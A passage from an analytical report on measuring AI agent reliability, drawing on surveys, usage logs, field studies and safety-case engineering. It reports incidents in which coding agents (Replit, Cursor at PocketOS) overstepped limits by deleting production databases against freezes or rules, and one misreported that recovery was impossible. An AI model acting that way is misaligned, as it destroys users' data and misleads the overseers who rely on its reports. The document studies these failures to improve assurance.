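With samples this small, chance alone could produce a difference of about 13 points, so the 19-point fall is probably not just noise. But each round drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August group made the final purchasing decisions (53%, up from 44%), although the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a single month, which is hard to believe of the same companies and suggests that the groups differed in other ways. The share rose and then fell over the three rounds, which doesn't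 establish a trend.

The 56% also includes companies that only plan to do this. In August, 32% of respondents (about 38) already did it, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Allowing this is different from trusting automated evaluation, and in June only one respondent in twenty fully trusted it.

The last column is more relevant to a deployer, but it isn't a failure rate. The August figure is the share of companies with pre-release tests that had at least one such failure in a year, and it includes AI features that aren't agents. If every release that passed a company's tests had a 2% chance of failing a customer, a company with 47 releases a year would have a 61% chance of at least one failure. The surveys therefore show that failures can occur even after a release passes internal tests, but they are little help in judging how good those tests are.

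### What usage logs record

Logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people do. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how much freedom users give Claude Code, its coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's notes on the study put the figure above 40% for people with 750 or more sessions. The typical turn, meaning a stretch of work between user messages, lasted 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

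The rise from 20% to 40% may not reflect growing trust, because people who found the agent unreliable would rarely have stayed for 750 sessions. Anthropic's text, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), mentions another possible reason. The default setting at the time asked for approval of every action, and some users may have taken a while to change it.

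Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and called the difference a deployment overhang. It pointed to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a 50% success rate is a poor standard for deciding when to leave an agent alone. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, the same estimate implies 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. The length of an agent's turns isn't directly comparable to the time a person takes on a task, but part of the overhang may well be users responding sensibly to unreliable agents.

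Judging by more recent logs, a user's approval is often weak evidence that they checked the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex. In August it made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Later logs will therefore show more autonomy even if users don't trust the agent more.

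### Twice the code changes and no more reverts

The best field evidence in favour of agents comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double code changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's proposed changes rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The paper attributes at least a 1.5-fold increase to the AI tools, based on a comparison of each developer before and after they started using them.

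Reverts, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all the company's changes. That share should have risen if the agents had been producing much more broken code. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they can't rule out a slower decline. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while all changes rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody noticed or that somebody patched instead of undoing the change. Barnett's study of open-source projects found that agents' changes needed more later fixes than people's did.

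The company's data also allow a rare comparison of benchmark progress with results at work. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and two of them were widely regarded as big advances, partly because of their benchmark scores. After each release, AI users did not clearly gain more than colleagues who weren't using AI. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because only 36 developers were working without AI after the last release, and the comparison would miss improvements that reached everyone at once.

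In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps did not grow.

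Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and launch what agents write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that both matter equally at some stage. With *X* as the code arriving and *H* as the human effort, both starting at 1, output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

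If the code doubles and the human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code it rises by only 26%.

Unreliable agents would produce this gap between commits and releases because somebody has to check their work, but so would flawless agents at a company where people take as long as before to decide what to launch. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so the gap does not measure how often agents fail.

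### How review and easy tasks hide failures

Field data usually describe work that a person has already filtered. Suppose an agent gets a share *f* of its attempts wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, sends them back, and accepts all the correct ones. The share of accepted work that is faulty is then

*f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*)

| | Agent's failure rate | Failures the reviewer catches | Faulty share of accepted work |
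|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, careful reviewer | 40% | 90% | 6.3% |
| Strong agent, hurried reviewer | 10% | 30% | 7.2% |

Anyone who looked only at accepted work would think the weak agent was slightly better. If the lamp shop used the weak agent and removed the clerk who checks its refunds, the share of wrong refunds would rise from 6% to 40%.

In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent until researchers replaced one of its requests for approval with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures may understate how careful people are at work, because the testers weren't risking their own code and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such approvals with its automated check.

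At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Total volume tripled, so the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reverts stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that human review wasn't the only thing holding them down. But automated review spread from 19% to 84% of changes over the same period, and fewer faults get noticed when fewer people read the code.

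Open-source projects vary just as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and found that another person had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the projects it studied, most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. A merged change is therefore much better evidence in some projects than in others.

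People also choose which tasks to hand over. *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) describes a poll of more than 600 technology leaders, co-produced by the integration company Workato. Most of the leaders found agents more trustworthy outside their core business. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories, while the 12% rise in older ones could be due to chance. The label used for AI-written changes at the company in that study may also favour safer changes.

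The hypothetical shop agent in the section on statistics failed on 1% of routine refunds but 8.8% of all requests. If clerks gave it only routine refunds, its log would show a 1% failure rate. A log can also be biased in the opposite direction, because users who come to trust an agent may give it harder tasks. Its logged failure rate can then rise even as the agent improves.

The shop could avoid both problems by having the agent draft answers to a random sample of all incoming requests, including those that normally go to a person, and saving each draft before anyone corrects it. An auditor would then mark the drafts without knowing what the clerk had decided. This would take some clerks' time, but it would let the shop estimate the agent's own failure rate on its real mix of work.

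## Incident reports from deployed agents

The shop could audit a few hundred drafts to learn how often its agent gets a refund wrong, but the audit would almost certainly miss a failure as rare as the agent deleting the whole order database. Most of what people know about such failures comes from incident reports. In two of the most widely repeated reports, an agent deleted a company's live data, while a third probably didn't involve an agent.

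### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs software from plain-English requests. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to make an app for business contacts and posting about his progress. By about the ninth day, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the production database, which held the app's real data. By Lemkin's account, this included records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

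The agent told Lemkin it couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. Until then, the agent had been building and testing the app on the same database that held the live data. The customer and the company agree on the main facts, which makes this the best established of the three cases.

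A benchmark could have revealed this failure only if it had included a project that lasted for days, an early instruction to stop making changes, and data that mattered. Benchmarks usually give each attempt a fresh copy of the data and discard it afterwards, so losing it does no harm. They are also short, and a test that lasts twenty minutes can't show whether an agent still follows an instruction several days later. Rabanser and colleagues recall in an appendix that Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations in 2023, until Microsoft limited their length.

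### PocketOS, April 2026

Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but it deleted the company's database in nine seconds. During the 30-hour outage, rental companies couldn't see their bookings or customer records. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

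Most of this comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The published versions agree that the agent deleted something vital, but they conflict on almost everything else. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service in the code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups too. Mallett mentions neither the key nor the backups. If the agent did delete the backups, the company must have had another copy or some other way to restore the data. In a third version, Prada (2026) writes in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that the agent deleted the company's code instead of its data.

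The agent's motive is the least certain part. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". This is weak evidence, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer that may or may not describe what caused the action. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which is much easier to check. A log of the commands and keys that Cursor used would be better evidence than its apology.

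If the explanation is roughly right, then to catch this failure a benchmark would have needed a task with an obstacle, such as a login that doesn't work, and a powerful access key within the agent's reach. It would also have had to give credit for stopping. In a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench, nobody answers questions, so an agent that stops to ask for help scores zero, the same as one that destroys everything.

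Suppose that a risky fix has a 20% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of destroying data. On a pass/fail benchmark, trying it is worth 0.2 points on average, while stopping is worth nothing. If the benchmark deducts *L* points for irreversible damage, trying the fix is worth

0.2 − 0.01 × *L*

Stopping is the better choice only if the benchmark treats one deleted database as worse than 20 failed tasks (*L* > 20). A developer who trains an agent on ordinary pass/fail scores therefore rewards it for taking the risk.

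### The Swedish television season, October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to its unnamed sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarises the report and puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

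TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that her statement didn't quite rule out AI. Five days after the first report, TV4 gave a firmer denial. It had investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the show has to be edited again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

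A named executive and an investigation are better evidence than an unconfirmed account from unnamed sources, even though the broadcaster, TV4, has an interest in how the incident is seen and may know less about it than Mastiff, which ran the production. The case should count as human error unless new evidence emerges.

If TV4 is right that no agent was involved, no agent benchmark could have revealed the failure. If Aftonbladet's sources are right, a benchmark would have had to give an agent permission to delete files on a server holding the only usable copy. Even this is a guess, because nobody has described the agent's task or instructions.

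### Faults of the agent and faults around it

| | Agent | Access control | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Broke a freeze, then gave false information about recovery | Test work and live data shared a database | Worked |
| PocketOS | Broke a rule against destructive actions | Agent could delete live data | Company recovered its data; accounts of the backups conflict |
| Swedish television | No agent involved, according to TV4 | Unknown | Failed |

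A lasting loss usually needs more than one of these to go wrong. Let *a* be the chance that an agent issues a destructive command during a task, *b* the chance that its permissions let the command through, and *c* the chance that nobody can then restore the data. The chance of a lasting loss is

*a* × *b* × *c*

Suppose two companies use the same agent, which issues a destructive command once in 10,000 tasks. At the careful company, permissions block 99% of these commands and backups fail 1% of the time, so it loses data once in 100 million tasks. At the careless one, permissions block none of them and backups fail 10% of the time, so it loses data once in 100,000 tasks, a thousand times as often.

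Even a very good benchmark can only estimate *a*. The other two numbers depend on the deployer, and they may not be independent of each other. If the key that opens the database also opens the backups, *c* is close to 1 whenever *b* is. So it matters whether Smith is right that the PocketOS agent deleted the backups.

An agent that breaks a clear instruction is at fault, whatever permissions it has. Some engineers argue that such incidents aren't really the agent's fault, since no sensible company would give a new employee the power to delete everything. Crane makes a milder version of this argument, blaming an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe. He has some motive to spread the blame, but he is probably right. If the same agent were allowed to send refunds, it could send one to the wrong person, and no permission setting would stop it.

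### Enough runs to see a rare act

Suppose that one task in 1,000 puts an agent in the position described at PocketOS, where it is blocked and has access to a powerful key, and that the agent deletes something vital in 1% of those tasks. It would then make such a deletion in one of every 100,000 tasks overall.

A benchmark with 500 ordinary tasks, each run five times, has a 2.5% chance of producing this failure even once. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 runs. But a builder who sets up the dangerous situation deliberately needs only about 300, because the chance of getting through 300 such runs without the failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is well within a developer's budget, so benchmarks could plausibly have exposed both of the confirmed deletions if somebody had thought to include the right situation.

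Incident reports describe situations worth testing, although they can't be used to work out how often agents delete databases. If a developer runs an agent 300 times in one of these situations and it deletes data in three of the runs, the developer has found a fault to work on straight away.

The deployer learns less from the same test. It can convert a 1% rate in the staged situation into a rate for its own work only if it knows how often its agent ends up in that situation. The staged situation also has to be convincing enough that the agent doesn't recognise the test.

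### Would the Princeton metrics have given a warning?

Rabanser and colleagues end their paper with a table that links three real failures to their reliability metrics, and conclude that systematic testing could have identified each weakness before release. They did not test the three systems, so they argue for these links in hindsight.

For the Replit incident, they name two metrics. One is harm severity, which is 1 minus the average severity of the runs in which an agent broke a rule. Each of these runs has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its worst violation, so a deleted database counts only four times as much as a minor error. An agent that commits minor violations in 50 of 1,000 runs scores 0.75. If it also deletes a production database in one further run, its score falls to about 0.74. Someone comparing only the scores would miss the deletion, even though it appears in the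 individual verdicts.

The instructions for the model that judges severity make such a warning even less likely. The judge must give a lower severity to operations on test or temporary data, and all the data in a benchmark are test data. For GAIA, the judge also can't count harmful code as a violation if a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) blocked it. An agent that tries to delete a database and is stopped by the sandbox might delete one at a company without a sandbox. A benchmark meant to warn deployers should therefore count attempts as well as damage, even though the GAIA rule is fair to an agent whose safeguards worked.

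The other metric for Replit is prompt robustness, which they say would show whether an agent still obeys an instruction not to delete the database when someone rewords it. The metric can't show this because it counts only completed tasks. An agent that completed every task would get a perfect score even if it broke the rule every time. Testing reworded instructions is still a sound idea, and a small change would fix the metric. The tester would reword the prohibition and count how often the agent breaks it.

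Their best link between an incident and a metric concerns OpenAI's Operator, the agent that bought something without its user's confirmation. Their compliance metric is the share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule, and a test can easily check the rule "ask before paying". Their second suggestion for Operator, comparing its sequences of actions across runs, is much weaker, because an agent can consistently fail to ask for confirmation, and the order of actions also varies a good deal across harmless runs.

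The last case is a New York City chatbot that gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. Checking whether it was confident only when its answers were correct would have exposed the problem, if someone had written the correct answers. Checking whether it gave the same answer each time would have helped only if its answers varied.

These metrics would therefore have helped only in tests where such failures were possible. τ-bench's airline agent works through booking functions that cannot delete the airline's whole database, so no scoring method could detect that failure. Rabanser and colleagues make a better case for measuring side effects with their example of two file-management agents. Both complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by putting files in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents when it fails. Accuracy does not measure how much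 worse the second agent's failures are.

### The missing denominator

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases of AI agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, including a product for guarding agents, so it has a commercial reason to find many cases and make them sound alarming. Even if all 188 are accurate, the count alone can't show how dangerous agents are, because the rate of damage depends on how many tasks the agents performed. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million tasks, but one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

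The number of incidents that a collection contains depends on three things:

reports = tasks × failure rate × share of failures that become public

The number of reported incidents is known, but the number of tasks agents perform and the share of failures that companies report are not. If agents do three times as much work next year and reported incidents double, the number of reports per task will have fallen by a third. The count would also change if companies became more or less willing to admit mistakes, even if the agents stayed the same.

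Road safety researchers can calculate a death rate per 100 million miles because officials count the deaths and estimate the miles. There is no equivalent public rate for agents. Developers could estimate a similar one, since they know roughly how many sessions they serve. OpenAI's replays of its staff's coding work are better evidence of how often incidents happen than any list of disasters, although they cover only internal work at one company.

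Public reports also over-represent dramatic cases. A database deleted in nine seconds, followed by a written apology, is more likely to be reported than a shop's refund for the wrong lamp. In VentureBeat's August survey, most companies with pre-release tests had seen a feature pass and then fail a customer, but few of those failures can have made the news. A shop that planned its safeguards around published incidents would prepare for the loss of its database but might overlook the small errors that are likely to cost it more over a year.

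Some of the published cases are also wrong. By the afternoon of 14 October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was describing the claims about the Swedish show as disputed. A day later, Prada still blamed an agent, although the summary line above the story gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup. A collection built from the first day's coverage would have included an agent incident that probably never happened. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company may blame an agent's error on an employee or an ordinary technical fault.

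Independent collections avoid the vendor's conflict of interest but not these problems. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, and the OECD's incident monitor both rely heavily on news coverage. They also cover every kind of AI, so a researcher would have to separate incidents involving agents from those involving chatbots, face recognition and faked videos. They are still better than a vendor's website for checking whether a case has a second source.

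Finally, outsiders can rarely rerun an incident, because they would need the company's code, its permissions, the exact instructions and the same version of the model, and companies seldom publish any of these. A single rerun would also prove little. An agent that deletes the database in 1% of such situations has a 37% chance of completing 100 faithful reruns without deleting it. A developer that says a new model handled the PocketOS scenario safely should therefore report how many times it ran the scenario and whether the model had a working key.

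## Engineering practice: what assurance uses besides benchmarks

Aircraft makers face the same shortage of evidence as the lamp shop, since nobody can test flight software for the billions of hours needed to show that it meets its safety target. Airliners still enter service because their makers combine tests with other evidence and with designs that limit the damage when something fails.

### How other industries justify confidence

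Engineers begin with a stated use, such as carrying passengers through icing conditions. They then do a hazard analysis, listing how each part could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. For the refund agent, the list might include paying twice after a timeout, paying the wrong customer and adding a zero to the amount. Aviation engineers class each hazard from minor to catastrophic, and the worst failures have to be the rarest, as Rabanser and colleagues explain in a survey of these standards.

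The design then has to limit what a failure can do. In a chemical plant, a relief valve opens if the controller lets the pressure in a tank get too high. If the controller does this once a year and the valve fails one time in a thousand, the tank should burst about once in a thousand years, as long as the two don't fail for the same reason. Engineers can test how often the controller and the valve each fail, but they can't test for a burst that rare. IEC 61508, the main standard for such protective systems, has four levels. A system may fail up to one in ten times it is needed at the lowest level, and up to one in ten thousand at the highest.

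Software doesn't wear out, so engineers assure it differently from hardware. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more of this work they have to do. Once a system is in service, operators report faults, and the parts affected by a significant change are reviewed again.

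### A better agent, a check and a cap

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agent now handles 10,000 refunds a day. It gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs the shop $80, for a total of $8,000 a day. A model that made half as many errors would save $4,000 a day. Keeping the old model and adding a check that catches 80% of errors before the refund is paid would save $6,400 a day, minus the cost of the check.

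The check is the better choice only if it costs less than $2,400 a day, or 24 cents a refund. To meet that limit, a clerk paid $25 an hour would have to review each refund in under 35 seconds. Software would be cheaper, but it will also stop some correct refunds. If it stops 2% of them, clerks will have to review 198 correct refunds a day along with the 80 incorrect ones. At five minutes each, that is about 23 hours of work a day, or $580 in wages.

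Neither change limits the worst loss. Even the better model could drop a decimal point and turn an $80 refund into $8,000, and a check that misses a fifth of errors could miss this one. A check with that miss rate would not reach even the lowest safety integrity level of IEC 61508. If the payment system refuses any refund above $200, no single refund can lose more than $200.

The shop also needs a limit on the total it refunds each hour. If a fault made the agent pay every refund twice, it would cost the shop $800,000 a day at an average refund of $80. Refunds normally come to about $33,000 an hour, so the payment system could stop paying them when the hour's total reaches $50,000, until a person investigates. If the fault began at the start of an hour, payments would stop after 45 minutes, with $25,000 lost.

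A cap also reduces the amount of testing the shop needs. Suppose the shop can afford to lose $400 a day, or 4 cents a refund, to rare large errors. If one error could cost $5,000, the shop has to show that such errors happen less than once in 125,000 refunds, which by the rule of three takes 375,000 refunds without one. With a $200 cap, the limit is once in 5,000 refunds, and showing that takes 15,000 refunds without such an error, or a day and a half of the shop's real requests.

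For any of this to work, the cap has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that must get a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. If that rule exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent may fail to follow it, as the Replit and PocketOS agents failed to follow theirs. The system should also add up refunds per order, or an agent could get around a $200 cap by splitting a $600 refund into three payments.

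### Tired reviewers, shared mistakes and lost value

An 80% catch rate is optimistic for people who approve refunds all day, judging by how few of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. If the shop's clerks caught 30% of errors, the check would only break even, because it would save $2,400 a day and their time, at 35 seconds per refund, would cost the same amount.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks judge human approval by how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as working with less supervision than its settings suggest. The paper also suggests mixing deliberate errors into the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It lists as an open question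 whether people who catch planted errors also catch unusual real ones. A shop that got a bad result could have its clerks review fewer refunds more carefully, such as those that a program has flagged.

A software checker doesn't tire, but if it's built on the same model as the agent, it may misread the refund policy in the same way. Suppose half of the agent's errors are misreadings that the checker shares. If the checker catches none of those and 80% of the rest, it saves $3,200 a day, less than the better model would. Pan and colleagues, in their paper on reliability engineering, note that a second agent with no new information only reprocesses the same evidence and may lose some of it. They recommend an independent gate that checks each action against fixed rules and that the agent can't switch off. For refunds, an ordinary program can confirm that the order exists, that the shop hasn't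 already refunded it, and that the money is going to the person who paid, but it can't tell whether the lamp arrived broken.

A tight limit removes more value in some jobs than in others. If 5% of refunds are above $200, clerks handle 500 a day and the agent keeps the other 9,500. An agent that maintains databases would lose much more, because dangerous commands are a large part of the work. Lorica reports a warning from Lyft engineers that an overly scripted agent can't cope with situations its developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends fraud and safety issues to people but doesn't prescribe every step the agent takes. That seems right for refunds too. The shop can restrict how much the agent pays and to whom, and leave it free to work out what happened to the order.

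### Where a benchmark enters a safety case

Engineers in many industries put all this evidence into a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The author makes one overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Pan and colleagues propose a version for AI called the reliability case, in which the author must also define failure and specify when the evidence expires.

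The shop's overall claim might be that errors will cost no more than $2,000 a day on average, and that no single fault can cost more than $50,000 before a person steps in.

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets at most 1% of refunds wrong | Benchmark results, then a trial on the shop's own old requests | A new model, tool or set of instructions |
| Checks stop 80% of the errors | Deliberate errors in the queue | Busier clerks or a new checking program |
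| No refund exceeds $200, and payments stop at $50,000 an hour | Attempts to break both limits | Another way for the agent to send money |
| Someone will notice if the error rate doubles | An audit of 200 random refunds a day | Fewer audits |

The first two claims imply a loss of 10,000 × 1% × 20% × $80 = $1,600 a day, which leaves $400 for rare large errors. A public benchmark contributes only to the first claim, mostly by helping the shop choose which agents to try on its own requests. Hsu and colleagues likewise call such results an input to a claim about a deployed agent but "never a substitute for one".

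The table also shows how much depends on the benchmark being right. If the real error rate were 3%, errors would cost $4,800 a day and the claim about the average would be false. But the hourly limit would still hold, and the first week's audit would find about 42 errors instead of 14, so the shop would learn why it was losing money.

Safety cases have failed badly when the people writing them assumed the system was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that this happened with the safety case for a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. A safety case for an AI agent could fail the same way, particularly if the team that wants to launch the agent also writes the case. Stating in advance what would invalidate each claim at least gives a sceptic something to check.

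### When the model changes every month

Some of this practice is hard to apply to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that general-purpose agents lack an agreed definition of failure, fixed operating conditions, and a known operational profile. The refund agent is an easier case because the shop can define a wrong refund and count its requests. An agent that browses the open web may encounter pages and tools that nobody listed beforehand.

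The method in DO-178C transfers least well to AI agents. Developers can trace a rule about refunds to a line in a conventional program, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that carries it out, so developers can only test whether the model follows the rule.

Agents also change faster than aircraft software. A supplier can replace an agent's model every few weeks, while an aircraft's approved software may stay the same for years. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, evidence about an agent expires after one month, or sooner if there is a material change. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks can also change its own behaviour between tests. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change of this kind as a repair that needs new approval.

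Some of this evidence becomes outdated sooner than the rest, though. Changing the model invalidates the test results in the first row of the table, but the payment system's limit will still block a $300 refund. A team that updates its agent often therefore has good reason to rely more on such limits and less on test scores.

Monitoring catches some problems that retesting misses, but with a delay. Suppose an update doubles the error rate to 2%. A week of audits covers 1,400 refunds and should find about 28 errors instead of the usual 14. If the shop sets its alarm at 22 errors, it will detect the change about nine times in ten and raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks. Without the check, the extra errors would have cost $56,000 by then.

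For this to work, the shop has to count refunds as well as errors. Pan and colleagues show why with 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. The four companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved over the two years, but Waymo's slight improvement could have been chance.

### Staged release in Utah

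On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Physician oversight loosens in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) lists them, based on the company's description. The last column below applies the rule of three to a stage in which nothing goes wrong.

| Stage | Physicians' role | Upper bound after a clean record |
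|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two approve every prescription in advance | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.75% (400 patients) |
| After that | One reviews a 10% sample each month | 3% for every 100 cases reviewed |

To move on, Nolla needs zero serious adverse events, 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and written approval from the state. In the first stage, the 3% bound on serious harm applies to the AI and two physicians together, because the physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. Patients depend on the AI alone only from the 101st onwards, so the second stage supplies 400 relevant cases, not 500. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as about 500 further patients, which would make the bound 0.6%.)

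An AI that agrees with the physicians on 95 of the first 100 cases meets the agreement target, but its true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%.

In the last stage, the bound depends on how many patients sign up. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would review 100, and nine clean months would lower the bound to about 0.3%. A dangerous prescription has a 90% chance of not being sampled, although physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. *Becker's Hospital Review* describes the sample as weekly, which would catch problems sooner but wouldn't change the bound if the share reviewed is the same. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so the last one can't begin before 28 December.

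Bounds like these would be alarming for a heart drug, but they are easier to accept here because the AI can prescribe only treatments that are applied to the skin, and a clinician handles anything else. That restriction probably protects patients more than the stages do.

Nolla's medical adviser also told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If the AI had handled all of them correctly, the bound would be 0.03%, much lower than the pilot can achieve, but it would apply only to cases like the ones tested. The pilot has far fewer cases, but they come from real patients photographing their faces with their own phones. Using the benchmark alongside the pilot is sensible because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

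An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows a harm that staged review can miss. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then sample about 10%. If all 250 were fine, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

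A physician who checks renewals one at a time may approve each one and still miss that problem. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that, by the state's account, the incidents reported so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is reassuring about sudden harm, but it is based on the company's own submissions and is little evidence about slow harm. State officials told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

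### Thresholds, profiles and official guidance

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety, which an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to full use, but they don't propose figures. They warn that a company might treat a passing score as sufficient and launch too early. A consistency threshold would also have the known flaws of the consistency score. Because Rabanser and colleagues measured agents on benchmarks, their experiment can't show whether agents above some threshold cause fewer failures in real use.

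The Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose is closer to a safety case. A bank, for example, would state how independently its agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. The profile also has pass-or-fail conditions, such as no attempt at a forbidden payment, and a high average can't make up for failing one. At the first level of assurance the bank only describes the agent, at the second the bank tests it, and at the third an independent assessor does. If the evidence for the four parts is at different levels, the whole profile gets the lowest one.

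This scheme uses benchmarks to compare agents, separately from assurance. An assessor can run agents from several banks through the same hidden scenarios, but the results add no assurance about how any agent behaves in its own bank. This separation helps keep readers from mistaking a ranking for a safety claim.

The profile was still a working draft in September 2026, and its trials with real deployments had not begun. Hsu and colleagues don't yet know which of its measures would best predict incidents. American banks have little else to guide them, because in April their regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk. In July, Singapore's monetary authority published a reference design that checks an agent's authority and limits before each action. A profile would describe this kind of control.

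NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks covers only part of the problem, and the agency has begun work on the rest. Pan and colleagues describe another 2026 draft, TEVV-Athlon, in which evaluators set objectives, build tests for the context, take measurements and then question the evidence. A further NIST report, AI 800-4, covers the difficulties of monitoring AI after release, such as noticing gradual changes in behaviour. NIST's general framework for AI risk sets no metric or threshold, as Hsu and colleagues point out, so a company can follow it faithfully without learning how often its agent fails.

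OpenAI's policy *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases for the company's own models and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Such a review could use the company's forecasts of misbehaviour as well as test scores. However, the policy is about the dangers of OpenAI's most capable models. A shop that builds a refund agent on one of them would still have to write its own safety case, since OpenAI doesn't know the shop's refund policy or what its payment system will allow.
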